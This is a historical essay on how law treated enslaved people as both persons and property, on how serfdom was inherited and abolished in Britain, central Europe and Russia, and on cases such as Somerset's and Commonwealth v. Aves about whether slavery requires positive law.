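Mann's prosecutors had compared a master to a parent, a tutor or the master of an apprentice, all of whom the law punished for excessive force. Judge Thomas Ruffin rejected the comparison. He reasoned that a parent's authority is for the child's good, but a slave works for someone else's profit, and not even the most stupid person could believe he did so out of natural duty or for his own happiness. Ruffin concluded that only force could make a slave obey, and that the master's power "must be absolute to render the submission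 of the slave perfect". He admitted that this was harsh and that everyone must reject it as a moral principle.

Judge Thomas Ruffin's argument in State v. Mann (1829) depends on Lydia, the enslaved woman in the case, being a person. An owner doesn't need absolute power over a cart, because a cart can't refuse to obey. Ruffin left Lydia without protection because she had a mind of her own and could see that she had no reason to obey.

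In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from slaves, even if free, were not citizens under the Constitution and so could not sue as citizens in federal court. The decision also protected slaveowners' property in the western territories. The majority did not deny that slaves were persons. The headnotes, as transcribed by the State Historical Society of Iowa, describe slaves as "persons whom it was morally lawful to deal in as articles of property", and a person in this sense might have no rights at all.

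Two years later Chief Justice Roger Taney, who had written the main opinion in *Dred Scott*, heard *United States v. Amy* (1859) in the federal circuit court in Virginia. A jury had convicted Amy, an enslaved woman, of stealing a letter from a post office, under a statute that punished "any person" who did so with two to ten years in prison. John Howard, the lawyer for her owner, Samuel Hairston, argued that a slave was not a person in law. If she were, he said, she would be entitled to a jury of her equals, and the court would have to summon twelve slaves from the fields and address them as gentlemen. He also argued that by imprisoning her the government would take Hairston's property for public use without paying for it. Howard thought she "ought to be whipped, and sent about her business" instead. The prosecutor replied that the judges had only to look at her to see that she was a person.

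Taney upheld the conviction. He noted that the Constitution used the word "person" for slaves even in the clauses that protected slavery, and that if the statute exempted them, criminals could train slaves to rob the mail. In his view, a slave had a "twofold character". If the army forced a slave to drive its wagons, it used him as property and had to pay his owner. If a court imprisoned a slave for a crime, it dealt with him as a person, and the Constitution did not require it to compensate anyone. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)*, Taney's view gave enslaved people obligations but gave rights only to slaveholders.

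Hairston lost Amy's labour because the law treated her as a person, so the double status did not always benefit owners. Some states tried to persuade owners to accept such losses by compensating them. According to Howard, Virginia and Maryland paid the full value of a slave they executed, while in states that paid less, owners often rushed an accused slave across the border and sold him.

The Supreme Court of Alabama gave the fullest statement of the doctrine in *Creswell's Executor v. Walker* (1861). A will had directed the executor to free slaves by taking them to a free state or to Liberia, "as the said slaves may prefer". Judge R. W. Walker held that the gift failed because it required the slaves to choose. He reasoned that a choice that took property from one person and gave freedom to another was a civil act, and slaves could not perform civil acts. Courts in six other southern states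 had upheld wills that let slaves choose between freedom and slavery, but Walker thought that all except Georgia's had assumed the point without deciding it.

Thomas Cobb, a Georgian who wrote a treatise on slave law and did not oppose slavery, had already objected to this doctrine. He asked, in effect, how slaves could be guilty of crimes if they had no will. Walker answered that slaves could commit crimes because they were rational human beings, but could not perform civil acts because they were slaves. In civil acts, he wrote, "they are things, not persons". This does not really answer Cobb's objection. Walker agreed that slaves had intellect, conscience and will, then ignored all three whenever a slave might gain by using them. He openly gave public policy as the reason.

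The same court ruled in *Martin v. Reed*, also in 1861, that a slave could not own anything of value or make or receive a binding promise. Alabama therefore had no equivalent of the peculium, and this could hurt free people too. Tushnet's *The American Law of Slavery, 1810-1860* describes an 1835 Alabama decision that an owner was not liable for harm a slave negligently caused while outside the owner's employment and control. The victim could not collect from the slave either.

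### Protections and rights

In the examples so far, judges and lawmakers recognised a slave as a person mainly to punish the slave, and sometimes to benefit the slaveholding states. Laws against killing slaves are an exception. In *State v. Jones* (1821), as Tushnet recounts, the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a white man who killed a slave could be guilty of murder. A judge in North Carolina's *State v. Reed* (1823) challenged anyone to show him a law that put a slave's life at the master's disposal. In 1839 Ruffin himself upheld an owner's conviction for murdering his own slave. Alabama also punished cruelty, and required owners to feed and clothe their slaves and to care for them in old age.

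These laws treated slaves as more than property, since destroying one's own property is not murder. But slaves could not sue over an injury, and they generally could not testify against a white person. Abolitionists concluded that the laws were a sham. Tushnet thinks this goes too far, and cites an 1848 South Carolina case in which an overseer's evidence led to a penalty for an owner who had not given his slaves enough food or clothing. It is unclear how often that happened, and reported cases are a poor guide. Still, the protective laws only partly break the pattern, because they gave other people duties towards slaves that the slaves themselves could not enforce.

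Freedom suits gave people held as slaves some power. Walker listed the right to sue for freedom as the one exception to a slave's inability to sue. Roman law had avoided even this exception by having a free representative bring the claim, so that no slave would have been a party to a lawsuit if the claim failed. Alabama's exception was narrow. *The Alabama Supreme Court on Slaves*, from Auburn University Libraries, summarises an 1849 case in which Milly Walker, who said she was free, sought habeas corpus, the usual quick remedy for unlawful detention. The judges presumed that she was a slave and refused, because the procedure would have denied her owner a jury trial. A person who won a freedom suit had usually shown that the owner had no right to hold them, so these suits gave no rights to anyone whom the law did regard as a slave.

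Self-purchase in Spanish America is the hardest case to fit into the pattern. In Cuba, under a custom called *coartación*, which the colonial government wrote into its regulations in 1842, a slave could make a down payment on the price of freedom. If slave and owner disagreed about the price, officials had it assessed, and the owner could not raise it afterwards. The slave thus had a right against the owner while still a slave. In Rome, by contrast, self-purchase required the owner's consent, and Alabama courts would not enforce a promise to sell a slave his freedom.

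The historian Frank Tannenbaum argued that Spanish American law recognised the slave's "moral personality" far more than English and American law did. Tushnet disagrees and finds no significant differences between the specific rules of these legal systems. He may be right about cruelty and killing, but *coartación* looks like a significant difference. Even so, it required Cuban slaves to pay their owners the full assessed price for the freedom that others had from birth.

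### Contradiction or workable arrangement?

Some historians regard this double status as a contradiction that weakened slavery, and others as an arrangement that worked well for owners. The anthropologist Claude Meillassoux's observations support the second view. He called the idea of a human being as an object an untenable fiction, but observed that slaves were worth more than tools or cattle because they could reason, and that managing them well meant appealing to duty and obedience. An owner wanted both a person who could do the work and property he could sell. Criminal trials suited this arrangement because whipping on the plantation could not deal with everything. Farnell (2007) found that Alabama's legislature and courts were much more involved in managing slavery than the usual picture of private discipline suggests.

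The arrangement also lasted. Rome maintained it for centuries, and southern judges who noticed a conflict between the slave's status as a person and as property could resolve it by treating the slave less as a person. In 1821 Mississippi's court reasoned that if a slave could commit murder, it must be murder to kill a slave. In 1859 the same court called such reasoning "unmeaning twaddle" and held that an enslaved man could not be indicted under the common law for raping an enslaved woman, giving up the chance to punish him rather than extend the law's protection to her. Tushnet attributes the change partly to Mississippi's 1824 criminal code, which led judges to look for exact statutory words instead of reasoning by analogy as they had before, and partly to the politics of the 1850s.

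The arguments that this double status made possible are evidence that it was a damaging contradiction. The Mississippi judges of 1821 had inferred a right from a duty, and it is hard to see why the same reasoning should apply only to killing. If slaves were rational enough to be hanged for their crimes, they were rational enough to marry, to testify and to choose to emigrate to Liberia. The French jurist Jean Carbonnier believed that Roman law's recognition of slaves' humanity would eventually destroy slavery.

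Opponents of slavery outside the South could use what southern judges wrote. Legal History Blog's *Greene on New Evidence on Old Case* (2009) notes that Ruffin's opinion in *State v. Mann* had more influence among abolitionists than in the South. Harriet Beecher Stowe, the author of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, admired the opinion's clarity and dignity but thought its results dreadful. Ruffin had written that the master's power could not be defended as a moral right, so abolitionists could quote a slaveholding state's own judge on that point.

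## How did serfdom pass from parent to child, and how was it ended?

A serf's child inherited the parents' bond to a lord and usually needed the lord's permission to marry or leave. According to Munro's *The Economic History of Modern Europe to 1914* (2013), the lord could generally demand rent and labour more or less as he liked, and could sell a serf who was his personal property. In most places, though, a buyer could get the serfs only by buying the land.

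Because of this link to land, people could become serfs in ways other than birth. The Prussian edict of 1807 barred anyone from becoming a serf by birth, marriage, contract or taking over a serf's holding. A lord thus had one claim on the person and another on whoever farmed the land. Reformers could free the person but keep the dues on the land, and in Central and Eastern Europe those dues usually remained for years or decades.

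### England and Scotland

English villeinage descended through the father. Blackstone explains that a villein's child by a free wife was a villein, while a free man's child by a villein wife was free, which he notes reversed the Roman maxim. A child born outside marriage was free whoever the parents were, because the law regarded the child as nobody's son, with no father to inherit villeinage from. In Virginia after 1662, an enslaved woman's child also had no legal father but was born a slave.

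Most villeins belonged to a manor and passed with it. Blackstone also describes villeins "in gross", whom the lord owned personally and could transfer by deed, so English law allowed the sale of a person without land. Parliament never abolished villeinage. After the Black Death made labour scarce, lords gradually accepted money rents in place of work, and villein holdings turned into copyhold, a tenure that the manor court recorded in its rolls. No villeins were left by the early seventeenth century, but the status still existed in law when lawyers argued over it in Somerset's case in 1772.

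While villeinage was dying out in England, a new form of bondage began in the Scottish coal mines. In 1606 the Scottish Parliament forbade employers to hire a collier, coal-bearer or salt worker who had no written release from their last master, and let that master reclaim the worker within a year and a day. Coal owners and judges used this ban on poaching workers to bind colliers for life, and whoever acquired a pit acquired its colliers too. The Scottish Parliament's 1701 act against wrongful imprisonment excluded colliers.

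The act of 1606 did not mention colliers' children. By custom, a coal owner paid the parents at a child's baptism, and this was said to bind the child to the pit. It is unclear how often owners did this, but the practice suggests that they did not think birth alone gave them a right to the child, so they arranged something that looked like a contract, with the father agreeing on the baby's behalf.

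In 1775 the British Parliament described colliers as living in "a state of slavery or bondage" and complained that this discouraged people from entering the trade. An act that year made new colliers free at once and let existing ones claim freedom after three to ten years, depending on their age. They had to claim it in court, and many never did. A second act in 1799 freed the rest.

### The Habsburg lands and Prussia

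On 1 November 1781 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II abolished personal serfdom in Bohemia, Moravia and Silesia. In his printed proclamation, *Wir Joseph der Zweyte, von Gottes Gnaden erwählter Römischer Kaiser*, he cited the benefit to agriculture and industry as a reason. According to the translation in *Emperor Joseph II's Patent on Serfdom* (German History in Documents and Images), villagers could marry after giving notice, move to another manor in the province and learn any trade. Lords had to issue the necessary certificates free of charge.

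Lords also lost the right to domestic service, except from orphans, who might still owe up to three years. The German text, *Das Patent Josephs II. zur Aufhebung der Leibeigenschaft* (German History in Documents and Images), explains that the lord acted as the orphans' guardian without pay. He could therefore claim their labour in return for looking after their affairs, but no longer because he was their parents' lord.

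Joseph kept the *robot*, the labour that a peasant owed for his holding. A peasant could now leave the manor, but if he stayed and farmed, he still had to work for the lord. A separate patent of the same day, *Patent Kaiser Josephs II. über den Erwerb der untertänigen Gründe* (German History in Documents and Images), covered peasants who wanted to buy their holdings. It required officials to ensure that nobody forced them to buy or imposed oppressive terms.

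German History in Documents and Images argues that historians have exaggerated what Joseph did. Outside Galicia, it says, few villagers were personal serfs in the strict legal sense, and most were "subjects" who already had many of the rights of free people. For example, a farmer might be able to leave if he paid the lord a moderate fee. Even so, villagers' children gained from free certificates and an open choice of trade, and they no longer had to buy their way out.

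As Lumen Learning notes, serfdom in the Habsburg Empire fully ended only in 1848. The Austrian law of that September gave lords no compensation for rights that came from personal subjection, but moderate compensation for labour and dues that came from land. In most of the Austrian lands, the peasants paid a third of the assessed value, the province paid a third, and the lord gave up the rest.

Prussian villagers lived under what lawyers called hereditary subjection. The Prussian legal code of 1794 rejected serfdom as a kind of personal slavery, but it still tied these villagers to the estate and gave the lord a direct claim on their children. Children old enough to work had to offer their labor to him before anyone else, and on many estates they spent several years as farm servants at wages well below what they could have earned elsewhere.

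King Frederick William III abolished hereditary subjection in the October Edict of 9 October 1807 (translated in German History in Documents and Images, *The Prussian "October Edict" of 1807*), after Napoleon had defeated Prussia and the treasury could not afford to help the king's subjects directly. He appealed to justice but also complained that the old restrictions lowered the value of labour. From the day of the edict, nobody could become a serf by birth, and peasants with hereditary or similarly secure holdings were free, with their wives and children. There were to be "only free persons" after Martinmas (11 November) 1810, but until then a newborn could be free while its parents were not.

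These free persons still owed any obligations attached to their land or to a special contract. The king left the land question to later edicts, which German History in Documents and Images dates to between 1811 and 1816. Under the edict of 1811, a peasant could end his dues and become the full owner of his farm by giving up a third of it to the lord, or half if his tenure was not hereditary. Many peasants with smaller farms never qualified. The October Edict also allowed lords, with official permission, to merge holdings that were not hereditary, and some villagers lost their farms to the lord's estate soon after gaining their freedom. Prussia removed most of the remaining labour dues in 1850, after the revolutions of 1848.

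### Russian serfdom

The tsars had been restricting peasants' movement since the late fifteenth century, and the law code of 1649 made these restrictions permanent. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017) explain that the code attached peasants to their estates and made leaving a crime. Lords could decide almost freely how much their serfs owed and whether they owed it in labour or payments. By the nineteenth century, lords could also buy, sell and lease serfs.

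Selling serfs without land brought Russian practice close to chattel slavery, though *Serfdom in Russia*, an encyclopedia article, seems to go too far in describing serfs by then as practically indistinguishable from slaves. The government placed some limits on such sales. In 1833 Nicholas I forbade owners to separate parents from their unmarried children, and in 1841 he stopped nobles who had no estate from buying serfs without land. Most serfs also had a house and plots to farm, and belonged to a village commune that shared out land and dues. Household serfs, who numbered about 1.5 million in 1858, worked as servants, usually had no plots, and were much closer to slaves.

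Conditions also varied widely between estates. *Russian Serfdom, Emancipation, and Land Inequality* (Nafziger, 2013) reports that lords in the fertile south demanded several days' labour a week or particular farm tasks, while many lords around Moscow, where the soil was poorer, let serfs leave to trade or work in factories as long as they sent money back. Nafziger writes that these payments often became a tax on serfs' earnings and had little to do with the land's value.

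In about 1819 the army officer Ivan Yakushkin offered to free his serfs but keep the farmland, which they could rent or work for a share of the crop. By his own account, they answered that they would rather leave things as they were, since they were his but the land was theirs. The government freed serfs in the Baltic provinces on roughly Yakushkin's terms between 1816 and 1819, and they became landless labourers.

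### The statutes of 1861

Alexander II turned to reform after Russia lost the Crimean War. He signed the statutes abolishing serfdom on 19 February 1861 (3 March in the Western calendar). According to David Moon's *The Abolition of Serfdom in Russia*, they directly affected about 22 million serfs and around 100,000 noble owners. Serfs gained personal freedom immediately and at no charge. Their lords could no longer sell, lease or imprison them, or raise their dues. Former serfs could marry without permission, own property, run businesses and go to court.

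Household serfs had to keep serving or paying their owners for two more years, after which they were free but had no right to land. Their owners got nothing else for them, so the state did not openly pay for people in the one case where no land was involved.

The law required peasants with land to buy it, and they kept paying their lord until they did. The commune and the lord first drew up a charter fixing the dues. The two sides agreed on about half of these charters, and officials imposed the rest. The commune, the lord and the state then made a contract for the purchase. Markevich and Zhuravskaya report that negotiations for 15% of former serfs were still unfinished in 1881, when a new law required the purchases to begin. Landlords who had mortgaged their estates to the state had reason to delay, because the state deducted the debt from what it paid them.

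The commune as a whole owed the instalments on the purchase price, called redemption payments, and it could make leaving difficult for members whose share it would have to cover. A child born in a Russian village in 1870 was legally free but grew up in a household that owed money for its former lord's land. The government cancelled the payments from the start of 1907.

### Did the price of land include the price of a person?

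Officials based the price on the yearly due and did not value the land directly. They asked what sum, at 6% interest, would bring in the same amount each year. For a household that owed 10 roubles a year, the calculation went like this:

| Item | Roubles |
|---|---|
| Yearly due to the lord | 10 |
| Redemption price (10 ÷ 0.06) | 166.67 |
| State's advance to the lord (80%) | 133.33 |
| Remainder, for the peasants to pay the lord directly (20%) | 33.33 |
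| Yearly repayment to the state (6% of the advance) | 8 |
| Total repayments over 49 years | 392 |

If the lord demanded the purchase without the peasants' agreement, he had to give up the remaining 20%. Most of the contracts lords had made by 1875 were of this kind.

The household repaid almost three times the advance, mostly because the loan was so long. The implied interest rate was about 5.6% a year, and the household paid 2 roubles a year less than before. The price is more suspicious than the interest. Suppose the land would have rented for only 6 roubles, and the lord had been collecting the other 4 from the serf's wages at a Moscow cotton mill. At 6%, land that rents for 6 roubles is worth 100. The other 67 roubles of the price paid the lord for giving up his claim on those wages, although personal freedom officially cost nothing.

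The way officials divided the due between units of land also suggests that it compensated lords for the serf's labour as well as the land. In the less fertile provinces, they assigned about half of the full due to a household's first desiatina (a little over a hectare) and much less to each further one. A lord who had been taxing a serf's labour needed a high charge on even a very small plot, or he would lose most of that income when the serf took less land. Fertility does not explain the difference, since the first hectare is not several times as fertile as the third.

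The usual evidence for overcharging comes from the statistician A. E. Lositskii, who compared redemption prices with land prices in 1906. He found that former serfs were charged 867 million roubles, before interest, for land worth about 648 million at the market prices of 1863 to 1872. The gap was widest outside the fertile black-earth belt, where they were charged 342 million for land worth about 180 million. In the western provinces, where the government had cut the dues after the Polish rising of 1863, the price almost matched the land's value. One would expect this pattern if lords near Moscow were selling their claim on wages along with the land. *Redemption Payments*, an encyclopedia entry, takes the same view of the charges and adds that most households got less land than they had farmed as serfs.

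Hoch (2004) argues in *Did Russia's Emancipated Serfs Really Pay Too Much for Too Little Land?* that the land prices behind this comparison are badly flawed. Small plots cost more per desiatina than large tracts, and peasants mostly bought small ones, so an average dominated by large sales undervalues what they received. Weighting the prices by the size of purchase, he valued the land at 1,070 million roubles or more. Even outside the black-earth belt, his figure of 378 million is above the price Lositskii reported. If Hoch is right, former serfs as a group paid less than the land was worth.

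Hoch's correction is reasonable but may go too far. The price of a small plot in the 1860s partly reflected the reform, which had left many peasants short of land and competing to buy more. National totals can also obscure what happened on estates where peasants paid most of their dues from wages. Nafziger found that peasants on state land, who had no private lord, received larger allotments at a lower cost. The government may have been more generous with its own land, but the difference would also arise if private lords were charging for something besides land. The formula allowed lords to be paid for persons, but whether this happened on average depends on land prices that historians still dispute.

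### What abolition did to the Russian economy

Former serfs became more productive after 1861. To measure how much of this was due to abolition, *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compares 46 provinces of European Russia before and after the reform. In 1858 private serfs made up 83% of the rural population in Mogilev but only 0.1% in Arkhangelsk. If abolition raised productivity, provinces with a larger share of serfs should have improved more, relative to their own earlier trends.

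These provinces might have improved for other reasons, so the economists adjusted for soil quality and distance from Moscow. They also used Catherine the Great's confiscation of monastery lands in 1764, which had turned the monasteries' serfs into state peasants. Provinces where monasteries had owned many serfs therefore had fewer private serfs in 1858, for a reason that had little to do with their economic prospects in the 1860s.

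Abolition raised Russia's GDP by 17.7% in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to the results summarised in the American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018). Output rose by 16% in agriculture and 37% in industry. Men born to former serf families after the reform were on average 0.78 centimetres taller than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that they ate better as children. A 2017 draft of the study put this gain at 1.35 centimetres, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method, though the estimate was positive in both versions.

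Their explanation is that serfs had held back because a good harvest showed the lord how much they could produce, and he could then raise their dues. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The reform fixed the dues, so former serfs could keep any extra they grew. This would explain why three-quarters of the gain came within ten years, too soon for better schooling or new machinery to have contributed much. The draft also includes a more direct test. They inferred from how readily lords and peasants later agreed on charters that lords in some provinces had kept dues stable even under serfdom. Grain yields in those provinces did not rise with emancipation.

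The transfer of land cancelled almost half of the gain in grain yields. The loss came from communes that periodically redistributed plots among households, since a family had little reason to improve a field that might soon go to a neighbour. The economists found no such loss where families kept their plots permanently.

These figures measure output, and a reform that slowed the growth of grain yields could still have benefited the people who received the land. Nafziger points out that Russian peasants, unlike African Americans after slavery, at least got title to some of the land they worked, although the commune usually held the title, which came with a debt.

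## Could slavery exist without a law creating it?

English and American judges mostly held that slavery could not exist without a law creating it. In their view nobody owns another person by nature, so a slaveowner needed a law that made the slave his property. That law usually had no force outside the place that made it. But the judges counted settled custom as law, so slavery could exist without a statute. Few doubted that a legislature could create slavery.

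### Somerset's case

In 1749 slave traders brought James Somerset from Africa to Virginia, where a Scottish merchant named Charles Steuart bought him. Steuart took him to England in 1769. Two years later Somerset left Steuart, who had him seized and put in irons on the *Ann and Mary*, a ship on the Thames. The ship was bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him.

*The Sommersett Case*, in Howell's State Trials, reports that three people swore Somerset was a prisoner on a ship, and that Lord Mansfield, chief justice of the Court of King's Bench, issued a writ of habeas corpus ordering its captain, John Knowles, to bring Somerset to court and justify holding him. Knowles answered that Somerset was Steuart's slave. If that reason was legally valid, Somerset would go back to the ship. *Somerset's Case and Its Antecedents in Imperial Perspective* (Van Cleve, 2006) reports that West Indian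 slaveholders paid for Steuart's side, while Somerset's lawyers worked for free.

Steuart's lawyers could rely on an opinion that Philip Yorke and Charles Talbot, the government's two chief law officers, had given in 1729. Yorke and Talbot stated that a slave did not become free by coming to England or by baptism, and that his master could compel him to return to the colonies, but they cited no authority and gave no reasons. In the report of *Somerset v. Stewart* (King's Bench, 1772), Mansfield remarks that they gave this opinion after dinner at Lincoln's Inn, when lawyers might be less accurate. But Yorke, by then Lord Chancellor Hardwicke, had defended it as a judge in 1749. He argued that the colonies were subject to English law, so if English law freed slaves in England, it would free every slave in the colonies too.

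Somerset's lawyers cited an earlier chief justice, John Holt, who had said that a Black person became free on entering England. His statement was weaker support than it sounds, because he made it while rejecting a seller's claim for the price of a slave and then advised the seller to plead that the slave had been in Virginia at the time of the sale.

Francis Hargrave, a junior barrister, made the main historical argument for Somerset. He argued that villeinage, by then extinct, was the only slavery English law had ever allowed. It could begin only in England, and a lord had to prove that it went back further than anyone could remember. No lord could prove this of a man born in Africa. Hargrave inferred that English law allowed no new kind of slavery. He also doubted that a man could lawfully contract to serve for life. If he could not, the law could hardly force the same service on someone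 who had never agreed to it.

James Wallace replied for Steuart that no English law prohibited slavery. Traders bought Africans in the West Indies, he said, "not because of positive law, but there being no law against it". Parliament had never stated whether anyone could own a slave in England, and the two sides drew different conclusions from this.

John Dunning, also arguing for Steuart, claimed only Somerset's service. He pointed out that magistrates could already make idle people work and bind poor children as apprentices without anyone's consent. William Davy, for Somerset, answered that special statutes authorised both practices. This was a good answer because it turned Dunning's examples into evidence that forced service needs a statute.

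Mansfield did not want to decide the case. He had seen five or six similar disputes settled, and he told Steuart that he could end this one by freeing Somerset. He also suggested that worried merchants apply to Parliament, where a motion on the slaveowners' behalf failed in May 1772. Dunning had put the number of slaves in England at about 14,000. Mansfield calculated that at £50 each, freeing them would cost their owners more than £700,000.

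Mansfield gave judgment on 22 June 1772. He said that holding a man in order to sell him abroad was so extreme an exercise of power that it was lawful only if the law of the country where it happened recognised it. No moral or political reasoning could introduce slavery, which was "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law". Positive law is law made by a legislature, ruler or settled custom. Mansfield found none in England that allowed what Steuart had done, so Somerset went free.

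### What Mansfield said and what he decided

Mansfield delivered the judgment orally, and no copy in his handwriting has turned up. The famous words calling slavery odious come from a report by Capel Lofft, an anti-slavery campaigner who, according to Lincoln's Inn, published the first printed report of the case. Colonial Williamsburg's *What Is Your Verdict?* notes that the version in the *Gentleman's Magazine* for June 1772 reports only that Steuart had no power to force Somerset onto a ship or send him back to the plantations, and does not call slavery odious.

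Lofft probably did not invent the passage, since most other accounts from the time contain similar reasoning. In *Somerset*, Wiecek (1974) treats Lofft's version as the standard text. Van Cleve prefers a detailed report that London newspapers printed within days, while the legal historian James Oldham prefers a manuscript. In the newspaper report, Mansfield said that courts could not now introduce slavery by reasoning from general principles, which limits what judges may do. In the manuscript, he said that slavery could never rest on such principles, which is a claim about slavery everywhere. Van Cleve finds support for the newspaper wording in a 1767 case, in which Mansfield argued that only positive law could justify punishing people for their religious opinions.

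The newspapers also disagreed about what Mansfield had decided. Van Cleve notes that some reported him as saying that every slave brought into England ought to be free, while others reported only that a master could not force a slave out of the country. Mansfield later took the narrow view. In *R. v. Inhabitants of Thames Ditton* in 1785, he said that the judgment had "only determined that a Master cannot by force carry his Slave out of England". That case concerned poor relief for a woman whose master had brought her to England as a slave, and lawyers on both sides accepted that she had remained in some form of servitude after she arrived.

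The encyclopedia entry *English Common Law, Slavery and* (Kaufmann 2008) notes that many people nevertheless believed Mansfield had freed every slave in Britain. Slaveowners were also unsure what he had decided. Estwick's *Considerations on the Negroe Cause Commonly So Called* attacked the judgment as contrary to what people had believed the law to be, though Van Cleve reports that some of the owners' lawyers preferred to argue that it had decided nothing. Van Cleve thinks Mansfield was deliberately vague so that each side could read the judgment as it liked. This is plausible, because Mansfield had said in an earlier case that he would rather leave the question unsettled. Slavery in the colonies continued as before.

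### The argument and its weakness

Mansfield's reasoning, as later judges used it, comes to this:

1. Nobody has a natural right to own another person.
2. So a person can be property only where a statute or settled custom makes them property.
3. No statute or custom here does so.
4. So nobody here can own this person.

Premise 2 puts the burden of proof on the owner. It rebuts Wallace's assumption that a man may do whatever no law prohibits. That rule is reasonable for a man's own affairs, but Steuart was asking for the right to keep someone else in chains.

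The weak point is premise 3, because a legislature can make it false by passing a law. Mansfield had more or less invited the merchants to ask for one. Custom could also make it false. In *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw wrote that he knew of no law that had established slavery in colonial Massachusetts, and presumed that it had crept in through a custom common to all the European colonies. Barbados planters had likewise been routinely leaving enslaved women's future children to their heirs. If custom is enough, slaveowners can create their own legal title by acting for long enough as though they already had it.

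Another of Somerset's lawyers, a Mr Alleyne, had offered Mansfield an argument without this weakness. He said that a man cannot part with all his rights and those of his descendants "without ceasing to be a man", and that no lesser power than the one that gave those rights can take them away. If he was right, no law could create ownership of a person, and Jamaica's slave laws were void even in Jamaica. Philosophers now defend a similar conclusion by appealing to self-ownership.

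The judges adopted a milder part of Alleyne's speech, in which he distinguished natural relations from "municipal" ones, which exist only under local law, and classed slavery as municipal. This let Mansfield free Somerset without ruling on the colonies, some of which were already close to revolt. Van Cleve argues that this reasoning still harmed the planters, because one legislature could abolish what another had created, perhaps without paying compensation.

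### Scotland and France

The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, went further than Mansfield in the case of Joseph Knight. John Wedderburn had bought Knight in Jamaica and brought him to Perthshire, where Knight married a servant named Annie Thomson. Wedderburn had dismissed her when he found she was pregnant, and he refused to give the couple a house. Knight wanted to leave and earn a living for his family. He lost before the local justices but won before the sheriff, and Wedderburn then appealed (National Records of Scotland, *Slavery, freedom or perpetual servitude?*).

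Wedderburn argued that even if Knight was not a slave in Scotland, he still owed service for life. In 1778 the judges rejected this by eight votes to four. They held that Wedderburn's power under Jamaican law, "being unjust, could not be supported in this country to any extent". They also held that he had no right to Knight's service for any length of time, a question Mansfield had left open in England.

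The Scottish court also gave a different reason from Mansfield, who had found no law

 for slavery, whereas the court said that the master's power was unjust. Lord Kames, one of the judges, said that "we sit here to enforce right not to enforce wrong", as African American Registry quotes him. This is closer to Alleyne's view, but the ruling applied only in Scotland, and the judges who voted for Knight did not all agree on why. The ruling also did not help the Scottish colliers who were still bound to their pits.

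French lawyers had long held that anyone who set foot in France was free. This is the free-soil principle, the doctrine that an enslaved person becomes free on entering a territory whose law does not recognise slavery. Hargrave told Mansfield about a man whose master had brought him to Paris. When the man tried to leave after ten years, his master had him jailed. He sued from prison, and the court declared him free.

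French colonists who wanted to bring slaves to France therefore needed an exception. A royal edict of 1716 let them bring slaves to be taught religion or a trade, but only if they followed detailed rules. If an owner broke the rules, the slave became free. The Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, refused to register the edict because it considered importing slavery unconstitutional. Wallace replied that the man in Hargrave's story had won only because his master had failed to register him. In 1777 Louis XVI tried to avoid such lawsuits by banning all Black people from entering France.

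### Slaves who travelled in the United States

Med was a young girl whom a Mrs Slater had brought from New Orleans to Boston. According to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Stone Collection*, Thomas Aves was keeping the child until Mrs Slater was ready to take her back to Louisiana as a slave. Opponents of slavery obtained a writ of habeas corpus, and the case became *Commonwealth v. Aves*.

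The Slaters' lawyer relied on the familiar rule that movable property remains its owner's wherever he takes it. On this argument, a visitor from Louisiana would still own his slave in Boston, just as he would still own his watch. Shaw answered that the rule covers only things that people everywhere treat as property. If it covered slaves, he wrote, the law of slavery would extend to every place where an owner chose to take them.

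In Commonwealth v. Aves (1836), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned that a slave brought to Massachusetts became free because no law there allowed an owner to hold or remove her, and other laws prohibited it. He did not think that entering the state changed her status. Med, the child in the case, was too young to say what she wanted, and her mother, a slave in Louisiana, had no legal power to decide for her. The court took Med from Thomas Aves, who was holding her, and put her in custody until a judge could appoint a guardian.

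Shaw accepted that slavery was lawful in Louisiana. He wrote that a Boston court would enforce a promissory note that a buyer had given for a slave in New Orleans. He also upheld the clause in the federal Constitution that required states to return fugitive slaves. Some abolitionists argued that the clause was void because it violated natural right, which was in effect Alleyne's argument. Shaw called them "overzealous philanthropists" and replied that independent states could have made the same agreement by treaty. But he read the clause strictly, as covering only slaves who had escaped. It did not cover Med, because her owner had brought her to Massachusetts.

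He left open whether an owner could take slaves through a free state on the way to somewhere else. That question reached New York's highest court in *Lemmon v. New York* (1860). Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon of Virginia were moving to Texas with eight slaves in 1852 and stopped in New York City to change ships. Louis Napoleon, a Black New Yorker, obtained a writ of habeas corpus, and a judge freed all eight. The high court upheld the decision by five votes to three.

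New York once let visitors keep their slaves there for up to nine months, but the legislature repealed that exception in 1841. If the Lemmons had come before then, the law would have let them keep their slaves during their visit. Pennsylvania had a similar exception for six months, and members of Congress could keep their household slaves there for longer. Whether a slave became free in these states could depend on when the owner visited or how long they stayed.

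### The high seas and the return journey

In 1820 an American patrol ship seized the *Antelope* off Florida with more than 250 captive Africans. Spain and Portugal claimed the captives on behalf of Spanish and Portuguese subjects. A lawyer arguing for the Africans' freedom applied Mansfield's reasoning. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case, he said that the claimants "must show a law, making such persons property", and that Spanish law had no force in the United States.

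Chief Justice John Marshall, in *The Antelope* (1825), agreed that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature. Everyone has a natural right to the fruits of their own labour, he wrote, and it seemed to follow that nobody else may take them by force. But he thought a judge had to go by the law of nations, which depended on what nations did, and for almost two centuries the nations of Europe and America had traded in slaves without objection. A nation could give up the trade only for its own people, so it remained lawful for the subjects of any government that had not banned it. The court rejected the Portuguese claim because no Portuguese owner had appeared, but let the Spanish claimants recover some of the captives. Others went to Liberia as free people.

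Marshall accepted premise 1 but still sent people into slavery. He looked for positive law in the practice of slave-trading nations, and the Africans they traded had no say in that practice.

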